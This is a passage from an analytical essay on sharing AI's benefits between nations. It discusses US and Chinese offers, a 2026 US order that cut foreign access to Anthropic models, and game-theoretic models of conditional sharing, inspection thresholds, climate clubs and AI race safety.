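Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department announced in December 2025, also favours countries with something to sell. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the Emirates have energy and capital. The Atlantic Council reports that signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products in return. The coalition aims to secure the supply chain and compete with China, and the Atlantic Council mentions no safety condition for joining. It warns that the coalition still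 depends on minerals from countries outside it, and recommends a fund to build refineries there. Without such a fund, those countries would keep exporting raw ore while others earned most of the money from it. This is a more likely case of exploitation than anything in the Gulf deals.

American officials and their supporters give reasons for these terms. CNAS argues that exporting chips will limit China's influence and spread "trusted democratic technologies", but that controls are still necessary because smugglers have supplied China with advanced chips. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said more bluntly at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack" (quoted in Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Carnegie Endowment).

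### China's offer

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. Vietnam, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Brunei signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

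President Xi Jinping announced the benefits the next day. Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, set up AI centres with six regional and international groupings, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. In the same speech, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), Xi said China wants to provide "international public goods", narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". He also said AI must always remain under human control, but objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far.

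Xi attached no safety condition to these benefits, and promised the training to developing countries in general, not only to members of WAICO. The training amounts to only about 1,000 places a year in total. China contributes more through its models with published weights. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. It also places Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released just before the conference, among the top three models on one index. A hospital that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so in Pettit's terms published weights are the least dominating benefit that either power offers.

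Chinese companies may not release their next models on the same terms. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to keep letting foreigners download their models' weights. Commercial pressure could also change the terms. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that nobody can charge much for a model that everyone can download. Chinese companies may eventually lack the money to keep releasing such models.

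Critics think that China expects something in return even when it sets no terms. Basu argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage. Basu also argues that a Chinese model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service says that China wants lasting influence "without direct political pressure", although Ukraine is not neutral about an organisation that Russia helped to found.

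None of this is conditional in the sense that China withholds a benefit until the recipient does something. So far, nobody seems to have shown that a country lost its training places because of how it voted, and Blablová notes that little is known about how WAICO works or who pays for it. Dependence is the better-supported worry. A country that gets its network, cloud and engineers' training from China is exposed to China in the same way that R is exposed to L, however friendly the terms were at the start. Basu adds that developing countries have so far used Chinese products without adopting Beijing's whole approach to AI governance, and would rather deal with several powers than choose one.

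### Eighteen days without two models

A government order can quickly end access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

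The government acted after hearing that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the government's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the government had some factual basis for its concern, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But they call it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on that basis.

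Foreign users lost fairly little in practice. They lost Fable, and some also lost Mythos, but Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), and few people had access to Mythos to begin with. Foreign users could still use Anthropic's older models and other companies' models. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted the whole restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Few hospitals or ministries could have come to rely on Fable within days, but the same order could have done far more damage after a year of use.

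The order is nonetheless a clear case of the power that worries Pettit. It applied to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan as well as to rivals, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). It set no condition that a foreign government could meet to keep its access, so even a country with perfect safety rules would have lost the models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, so the power was not wholly unchecked, but foreign governments got no notice or hearing. The News International reports that French and German intelligence agencies are now working with European companies instead.

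A government choosing a supplier for its tax office has to plan for the next twenty years, and it now knows that an ally can cut it off in an afternoon. It has to consider that risk even if, as Carter and Kramer could say, one short interruption hardly proves that another is likely.

### What developing states asked for

Developing countries raised both fairness and dependence at the UN in 2026. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Before it opened, its two co-chairs spoke to UN News in an interview that Global Issues republished as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Egriselda López of El Salvador said that some countries had strong infrastructure and research while others were still struggling to get people online. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that developing countries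 feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up.

At a Security Council session on AI in September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries should not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards that they had little part in writing. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, who chaired the debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. He counted 128 delegations that had raised AI at the UN that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports both speeches.

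Neither minister is reported to have asked for benefits free of safety rules. Leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced concern about AI's dangers that week, after several safety breaches. They wanted a part in making the rules, which a larger package from L would not give them. R might lose the same 6 under a training limit that it helped to write and that also binds L, but it would have much less reason to complain.

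In Shanghai in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). He wants developing countries to be able to build systems with their own data, languages and expertise. A fund could let them choose among suppliers instead of depending on one, provided that governments put money into it and no single donor could stop the payments.

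## How conditions are meant to buy safety

If no donor can stop a fund's payments, recipients do not have to worry about losing them, but donors cannot use the payments to press recipients to meet a safety condition. Supporters of conditional sharing want donors to keep that power because they expect most states to do too little about safety without it.

### Why states do too little on their own

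A state that restrains its AI industry bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the added safety. Suppose R's compliance is worth 40 to L, as before, and 1 to R. R will not comply on its own, because it would lose 6 to gain 1, even though the two states together would have a net gain of 35. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this problem, which economists call free-riding: countries gain when others restrict dangerous AI, but would rather keep their own advantages.

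The economist William Nordhaus studied the same problem in climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). The paper starts with a simple model in which countries differ only in size and each considers only the damage that emissions do at home. With ten equal countries, each sets its carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. With countries' actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of that level.

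A condition works by adding a private reward. L cannot keep R from enjoying a safer world, but it can refuse to give R a data centre. L therefore reserves the data centre for states that comply, so R gains something from restraint that it could not get by free-riding. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, call this issue linkage, because it ties negotiations over a good everyone enjoys to negotiations over a good that outsiders can be denied. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest both AI systems and compute as rewards for joining a safety regime.

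### When R accepts

R gains by accepting if

conditional benefit ≥ compliance cost + rival's offer − R's own gain in safety.

The rival's offer is whatever another supplier would give R for refusing. R's gain in safety includes only what its own compliance adds, because R benefits from the safety that other states produce whether or not it complies.

With no rival and no safety gain, R accepts because 9 is more than 6. If a rival offers R a package worth 4 for staying out, L's package has to be worth 10, so R refuses one worth 9. L could raise its offer, since it values R's compliance at 40, but the rival could raise its offer too, and L may face the same contest in dozens of countries. An agreement that includes the rival would end the bidding, which is one reason to want both the United States and China in it.

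A rival can also undermine L's offer without requiring R to refuse anything. O'Keefe expects *Chips for Peace* to compete with more "laissez-faire offers" of technology from China. R could accept such help and still comply with L's conditions. But if R can already download a good Chinese model for free, L's package may be worth only 5 to it instead of 9, which is less than the compliance cost.

L can offer less if complying also makes R safer. If R's people gained safety worth 4, L could match the rival's 4 with a package worth only 6. If the gain offset the whole burden of complying, L would not need to offer anything. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force adopt its rules against money laundering because they think doing so serves their own interests. L may therefore do better to help R see a danger than to reward R for acting against it.

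### When R keeps its promise

After joining, R could take the 9 and secretly ignore the condition. Suppose L stops the whole benefit if it catches R, and imposes no other penalty. If R complies, it gains 9 − 6 = 3. If it cheats, it gains 9 when undetected and nothing when caught, so its expected gain is 9(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detection. R does at least as well by complying only if *p* is at least 6/9, or about 67%. In general, the chance of detection must be at least the compliance cost divided by the benefit that R would lose.

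L may be unable to take back the whole benefit. If a fifth of it consists of chips or model weights that R already has, R can lose only 7.2, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 6/7.2, or 83%. If more than a third of the benefit is unrecoverable, R loses less than 6 when L catches it, so R still gains by cheating even if inspections are perfect.

| Share of the package that L cannot recover | Detection needed, package worth 9 | Detection needed, package worth 18 |
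|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| A fifth | 83% | 42% |
| A third | 100% | 50% |
| Half | No chance is high enough | 67% |

The table shows how hard it is to meet O'Keefe's demand for benefits that are safe to give to a state that might defect. L can keep more of the package under its control, which makes R more dependent, or it can offer a larger package, which costs more. Anything R keeps after cheating weakens the penalty. Cash may do no further harm, but chips or weights also give R the means to do what L was trying to prevent.

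Inspectors also have to catch cheating quickly. Suppose the 9 arrives at 1 a year for nine years and R cheats from the start. If L catches R after four years, R has already received 4, which is more than the 3 it would have gained by being honest. A penalty that only stops future payments must therefore come within three years.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to two rival powers that pause their frontier programmes. Neither pays the other, so the penalty for cheating is that the race resumes. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is less than half of what R's bargain requires, because a country that cheats here gains little compared with what it stands to lose.

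At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring good enough to deter a government that weighs the odds may do little to stop one that misjudges them or is willing to gamble.

Deterrence also weakens with time in Gan's model. Countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts its programme can catch up with the paused leader faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. The leader then has less time to notice, so it needs more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months. The payoffs are Gan's assumptions, so the dates are only illustrations, but a bargain with R would also have this problem, because an inspection system that is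 adequate when R signs may not be after R has bought more chips.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus's main proposal is a club whose members each set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. Members also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, four target carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At target prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, tariffs of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

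One of Nordhaus's examples has the same parts as R's decision. The target price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and save it $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a tariff it would lose $8.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out, but gain $36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining outsiders. The difference is $52.3 billion, so even after the $8.2 billion loss, joining would leave the United States $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

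A higher carbon price makes joining the club more expensive, while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. At medium tariffs, so many regions stayed out of the $100 club that the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. L might get R to accept inspections that cost it 6 in return for a package worth 9. If L then tightened the compute limit until compliance cost 12, R would refuse the same package, and L would get no safety from it.

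The model supports penalties more than conditional gifts. If every country joined, no country would pay the tariff, and only the fear of it would hold the club together. A country that stayed out would face a new tariff, as R faces new controls in case B. However, Nordhaus finds that even outsiders can be better off overall if the tariff is not too high, because they benefit from the members' emission cuts.

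Nordhaus left payments between members out of the model because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and someone can then propose a new deal that undoes theirs. L's package to R does not create this problem if L alone pays for it, but a common benefit fund governed by majority vote might.

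Nordhaus would also exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise, because a country struggling to provide clean water can hardly make the same commitment as a rich one. An AI agreement that offered these countries benefits only in return for compliance would be stricter with them than the climate club would be.

### Whose restraint matters

The participation rule covers what it takes to persuade R to comply, but not whether R's compliance is worth having. Leading states create most of the present danger from frontier AI, and they give benefits rather than receive them. If they accounted for nine-tenths of the danger, perfect compliance by every recipient would remove only the other tenth. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the related point that cooperation on safety is left to a few key decision-makers because frontier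 development is so concentrated.

Benefit sharing is a poor way to restrain those few. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront. A leading state is more likely to want its rival to stop too, and its willingness to agree may depend on how far ahead it is. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Using a two-player model, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could gain from a treaty, if it feared a catastrophe enough and did not value victory too highly. If it still refused, the state behind could offer it concessions, although benefit sharing is supposed to move benefits from the leader to the states behind it.

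Some recipients do matter now. MIRI considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join its proposed agreement, and expects most of them to be open to persuasion because they depend on trade with the United States or China. The Emirates, which plans to import large numbers of chips, is therefore a more important recipient than Malawi. Countries in the chip supply chain also matter because they can deny others the means to build large clusters. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests offering such countries, for example Taiwan, money and more American protection in return for help with export controls.

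The poorest countries cannot train a frontier model, so L mainly needs them to promise not to host researchers who leave member states. MIRI notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving could make a difference. Most poor countries would give up little by making this promise, so L does not need to offer a package worth 9 in return.

They could matter more as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $10 million in four years, which many more governments could afford. That gives L a reason to seek promises early, while R gives up little by keeping them. But a promise that means giving up 1 today may mean giving up 6 later, when R has engineers and a project of its own. The chance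 of detection needed to make R keep its promise would then rise from 11% to 67% unless L increased the benefit.

Justen also warns that states expecting large benefits for slowing their AI programmes may first speed them up to improve their bargaining position. Even without such tactics, the largest rewards would go to countries with chips and engineers. A leading state that wanted only to buy safety would therefore spend little where people most need the benefits.

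### Whether L will withdraw the benefit

The calculations so far assume that L always stops the benefit when it catches R cheating. If L does so only 70% of the time and inspectors catch 90% of cheating, R has a 63% chance of losing the benefit if it cheats, which is below the 67% needed to make honesty the better choice for R.

R has good reason to doubt that L will follow through on a threat to withhold AI. In Nordhaus's club, members gain from putting tariffs on outsiders, at least while the tariffs are low, so they are willing to carry out the threat. Nordhaus contrasts this with most sanctions, which also hurt the country that imposes them. Withholding AI usually hurts L too, because its companies lose sales and R may turn to a rival supplier.

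Buchner and colleagues examined a threat closer to L's. After the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, they asked whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could bring it back by excluding it from joint research and development. The threat would be credible only if all three would rather work without the United States than with it while it ignored its emissions target. Exclusion would also have been only partly effective, because some of the new knowledge would have reached the United States anyway. They concluded that their simulations did not seem to support the strategy.

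L's threat to withdraw benefits is even harder to believe when R's people need them. Suppose L's package includes the diagnostic system for R's clinics, and R's government secretly trains a forbidden model. If L switches the system off, it punishes patients for what their government did. L's own voters may object, and so may anyone who thinks L has a duty to relieve poverty. If R's government expects L to give in, it can cheat with little fear. Economists call a version of this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a donor that cannot bear to let people suffer has trouble attaching conditions to its help.

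L could say in advance that it will keep the diagnostic system running whatever happens and withdraw only the other benefits. That threat is easier to believe, but it may be too small. If the system accounts for 4 of the 9, R risks only 5 by cheating and saves 6, so even certain detection would not deter it.

The threat is more believable when cheating puts L itself in danger. In Gan's example, a country that discovers its rival cheating gets 1.0 by resuming its own programme and only 0.6 by waiting, so it does better by responding. The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, also shows that a leading state will cut off foreign users quickly when it fears for its security. But the order is weak evidence that such a state would cut off a poor country's clinics because inspectors found a small breach.

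### Whether R will believe L's promise

R also has to trust L to deliver. Suppose R bears the 6 first and receives the 9 only if L keeps its word. R then needs to believe there is at least a 6/9, or 67%, chance that L will do so, the same figure as for detection.

The controls that let L punish R also make it easier for L to cheat. Justen observes that a promise of API access therefore needs more credibility than a promise of cash. R might respond by asking for the whole benefit in advance. But once R had the 9 and L could not take it back, R would have no material reason to comply.

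Justen lists several ways to make American promises more believable, including a record of keeping smaller ones, oversight by an international institution and treaties ratified by Congress. The two sides could also move in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could start again if the United States broke the agreement. This protects China only if it can restart. After five years without a frontier programme, a country may have lost its engineers, and its old chips will be worth little.

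Escrow, which Justen mentions as a speculative idea, addresses both sides' fears. L could deposit money worth 9 to R with a neutral institution, which would pay R at the end if inspectors had found no violation and otherwise return the money to L. This would prevent L from withholding the money after R had complied, and R from taking the money and then cheating. Withholding a payment would also be easier for the institution than switching off a clinic's software would be for L. However, a country that needs help now may not be able to wait, and escrow works better for money than for continuing access to L's newest models.

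All these arrangements depend on L having something to lose. Justen thinks they may fail once L is far enough ahead. Extremely advanced AI might give L new weapons, enormous wealth or even protection from nuclear attack, and it could then break almost any promise with little harm to itself. It would hardly miss the money in escrow, and it might no longer need R's compliance. Other states may refuse a deal today because they expect this, even if they are wrong about what the technology will do. R would be safest with benefits it receives while L still needs its cooperation, but L cannot take those back if R cheats later.

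## What safety unconditional sharing can still buy

A benefit that L cannot take back gives R no material reason to obey L's conditions, but it may still make the world safer by changing what R, or a more dangerous rival, wants to do. A country that will share in AI's gains whoever wins the race has less reason to hurry. It might also drop its plans for a frontier programme, fear the leader less or accept common rules more readily. Some gifts, such as software that detects epidemics, reduce danger whatever the recipient thinks of the giver.

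### Making defeat less costly

Developers cut corners in a race partly because winning is so much better than losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so a careful team gives up speed. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which is 0.2 when enmity is 0.8 and the same as winning when enmity is 0.

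Suppose two teams know that one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.25, the lead divided by the enmity. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, which would be worth about 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05, so the follower does not try. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking it. The leader therefore stays at 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

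Lower enmity lets the leader take more care. When enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5, and when it is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects or sharing technologies. Sharing the prize should work too, because it directly raises what the loser gets.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the model. Competitors pledge part of any winnings to good causes, and the pledge takes effect only if all of them sign. Nobody has to inspect anyone's safety measures. Suppose each team in the race above thinks money given away is worth 80% as much as money the winner keeps. A pledge of half the prize would raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.45, and a pledge of 79% would make the race completely safe. The leader would gain even from the larger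 pledge, because without a pledge it has only a one in four chance of avoiding disaster.

This route assumes that money can compensate for losing the race. That is plausible for a company, which mainly loses profits. But a government may fear that the winner will use AI to disarm it, and money would do little to prevent that. The winner also has to value what the money pays for. In the same race, the leader would refuse every pledge if it valued a dollar given away at less than 20% of a dollar kept, as it might if the money went to an enemy government.

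### A race between equals

A second invented example shows how large the share might have to be. A and B are equally likely to win a prize of 100, and the winner pays the loser an agreed share. If both are careful, each can expect 50 whatever the share, since each is as likely to pay as to receive it. If one of them cuts safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, but there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

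Without sharing, A can expect 95% of 60, or 57, by cutting safety while B stays careful. B has the same incentive. If both cut safety, their odds are even again, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each can expect only 45. But A would expect even less, 38, if it stayed careful while B cut safety. Each therefore cuts safety whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

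If the winner pays the loser *s* per cent of the prize, A can expect this much from cutting safety:

0.95 × [0.6 × (100 − *s*) + 0.4 × *s*] = 57 − 0.19*s*

This falls to 50 when *s* is about 37. With any larger share, A does better by staying careful, even if B cuts.

A conditional share can be smaller and still deter A from cutting safety. If a loser that cut safety forfeits its share, A can expect only 0.95 × 0.6 × (100 − *s*), or 57 − 0.57*s*, by cutting safety, so a share of about 12% is enough. But inspectors then have to find out who cut safety.

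| Chance that inspectors detect a cut | Share needed to remove the temptation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 100% | 12% |

The winner also has a reason to accuse the loser falsely, because doing so lets the winner keep the whole prize. If A and B both expect false accusations, the conditional promise changes nothing. An unconditional share avoids this dispute because it depends only on who won.

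The share needed also depends on how dangerous it is to cut safety. If cutting safety adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, a share of 22% is enough, but if it adds 1%, the share has to be about 47%. When the added risk is above about 17%, A and B would be careful without any sharing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two profit-seeking firms, likewise finds that racing persists when the hazard is low. Sharing therefore matters most when rivals think, perhaps wrongly, that the danger is small.

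A small lead may raise the chance of winning by more than assumed here. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads bring larger chances of victory. If cutting safety raised A's chance of winning to 70%, the necessary share would be 43%.

These are very large payments, and they go to the rival that nearly won. By contrast, the Windfall Clause's sample schedule would take just under 10% of a $5 trillion profit, to benefit humanity as a whole. A promise to share with Malawi may be just, but it would not reduce B's temptation to cut safety.

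### A promise before the race and a gift after it

Sharing can make a race safer only if the rivals expect it when they decide how careful to be. Suppose A wins without having promised anything, and then generously gives B 37. B ends up as rich as it would have been under a promise, but by then both have cut safety and run a 10% risk of catastrophe. The gift may still be good, or even owed, and it may make rivals more trusting in a later race.

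Rivals also have to believe the promise. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will actually share, the promised share has to be about 74% to have the same effect.

Equal rivals should find such a promise easier to make, because it doesn't reduce what either can expect on average. If A had an 80% chance of winning, a share of 37% would reduce what it could expect from 80% of the prize to about 58%. That is a reason to seek promises before anyone has a clear lead. Bova and colleagues are more optimistic about waiting. In their model, firms that learn who is ahead often still want a pledge, and few would gain by abandoning one they had already made. The leading firms in that model are more willing to sign because they face much more danger. A leader with a 75% chance of disaster has little to lose by giving money away. But even these late pledges come before anyone has won.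 Once the winner has secured the prize, it no longer needs the pledge to protect it from disaster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI overtakes human scientists. At the start, each puts half its compute into making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The winner gets four times as much as each loser. If it gave each loser an eighth of its total, it would have only twice as much as each. In the model, the laboratories would then cut capabilities research to about 8% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 49%.

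A research limit on all three laboratories would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%, so sharing the prize achieves over a third of that reduction. Even if speed did not help a laboratory win, the chance would still be 12%, because each laboratory would ignore part of the danger it created for the others. The starting figures are assumptions from a forecasting exercise. If the initial danger is 25% instead of 75%, competition for the prize explains less of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes a similar approach to two states, whose interest in racing or pausing depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage.

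### When sharing narrows the gap

Sharing technology can reduce enmity, but it can also help a follower catch up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose that L's gift of technology halves enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 and halves L's lead from 0.2 to 0.1. L's safety is then 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, the same as before the gift. If the gift reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity, the race becomes more dangerous. Money avoids this problem unless the follower spends it on catching up.

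A closer race is not always more dangerous, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

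If the follower is weak, or does not much mind losing, it waits. Helping it catch up then makes the race more dangerous, because the follower now has a version worth deploying. But if the follower hates losing and its crude version has a decent chance of working, it will gamble while it is still behind. Helping that follower can make everyone safer, because with more knowledge it can deploy something equally powerful at less risk. In one illustration, the risk of disaster is 11% when a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, but 1% when a state that knows more deploys something equally powerful.

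A leading state would find it hard to know which kind of rival it faces. China is not far behind the United States, which might suggest a capable follower, but others can only guess how willing it is to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule about helping followers, and suggest it may be better to reduce enmity. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of the paper's examples with low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful versions of the technology if each deployment carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but always deploy them if the risk is below about 17%. A technique that lowered the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would make each deployment safer but encourage many more of them. This doesn't justify keeping safety research secret in general, because a large enough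 improvement still reduces the total risk, and a state that is already deploying the technology becomes safer immediately.

### Fewer reasons to build a frontier programme

A country might not build its own frontier models if it can use someone else's. Suppose a national programme would cost 8 and provide services worth 12, for a net gain of 4. If L offers free access to models that provide 9 of those 12, the programme adds only 3, which is less than it costs. Donating chips has the opposite effect. If L instead donates chips that cut the programme's cost from 8 to 2, the net gain rises to 10.

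Free access keeps the country from building its own programme only if the country expects the access to last. If it thinks the chance that L will cut it off is more than about 56%, the programme is worth building. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 will have raised such estimates. A country that values independence for its own sake at more than 5 would build the programme even if access from L were completely reliable.

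*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a related bargain. A leader gives a follower one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant, and the follower stops doing its own research. The arrangement also reduces accidents, because the follower uses only technology the leader has already tested.

Their bargain is conditional, but one of its results applies to unconditional sharing too. They consider a leader that cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. In some cases, the follower would rather save the cost of research and rely on the leader's discoveries, even if it had no chance of being caught. This is more likely when the decisive breakthrough seems far away, since the follower then gives up less by not looking for it.

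Stafford and Trager are more sceptical about money. A follower that receives a lump sum can keep the money and carry on racing. Regular payments may fail too, because a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer needs to pay, and the follower can foresee this. Like a lump sum, an unconditional grant is unlikely to stop a government that already wants a frontier programme, and it may help to pay for one.

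### Reassuring rivals

Some governments may want frontier AI because they fear what another government will do with it. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that allies and even adversaries would have less reason to race if they could get the security benefits of advanced AI while leaving most of the development to the United States. The United States could, for instance, offer them early-warning systems and better cyber defences, and make verifiable commitments not to build certain offensive systems.

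A gift reassures a rival only if a friendly giver would be more likely to make it than a hostile one. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that the United States wants to dominate it. If a friendly United States would share a medical model 80% of the time and a hostile one 60% of the time, receiving the model lowers China's estimate of hostility only from 50% to 43%. If a hostile United States would share it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 11%. The most reassuring gifts are therefore those that a hostile power would be reluctant to make, such as missile defences, which would limit what the giver could later do to the recipient. Justen includes missile defences among the security benefits that the United States could share, but a government may hesitate to offer them to a rival because of that same limit.

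An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that competitors respond to what they see each other do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

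The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

If governments behave similarly, a leader may reassure a rival more by visibly slowing down or making its own models safer than by sending the rival subsidised subscriptions. But the players risked only their own winnings, not a shared catastrophe, and nobody offered them a share of the other player's prize. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much unconditional sharing would improve safety.

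Openness does not always reassure rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that sees a close competitor has more reason to skimp on safety. L might calm a rival by revealing what it intends to do with AI but alarm it by revealing how far ahead L is.

### Making rules seem fair

Rules that people regard as fair are easier to enforce because fewer people try to get around them. Dennis and colleagues suggest that wider access to AI's benefits could strengthen recipients' support for the governance frameworks that leading states prefer.

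R gets an unconditional gift whether or not it complies, so the gift does not directly change the participation rule. It can help only if R's government or voters care whether the rules are fair. Suppose R loses 6 by complying, and 2 of that comes from voters' resentment at obeying rules that seem to benefit only rich countries. A fair share of AI's gains might remove that 2, but R would still lose 4. Goodwill is more likely to be enough for less burdensome rules, such as a promise not to host researchers who leave a treaty state. If R lost only 1 by making such a promise, and most of that was resentment, a gift might well persuade it to comply.

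Legitimacy could also help inspectors. An official who thinks the rules are fair may report a secret laboratory that satellites have missed. No one knows how often this would happen.

Developing countries asked at the UN for a say in making the rules, and gifts cannot replace that. Dennis and colleagues also want poorer countries to be represented in AI governance generally, including in discussions unrelated to benefit sharing. If a leading state writes the rules alone and then gives away free AI subscriptions, it may look as if it is using them to keep other countries from objecting.

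### Better defences in recipient states

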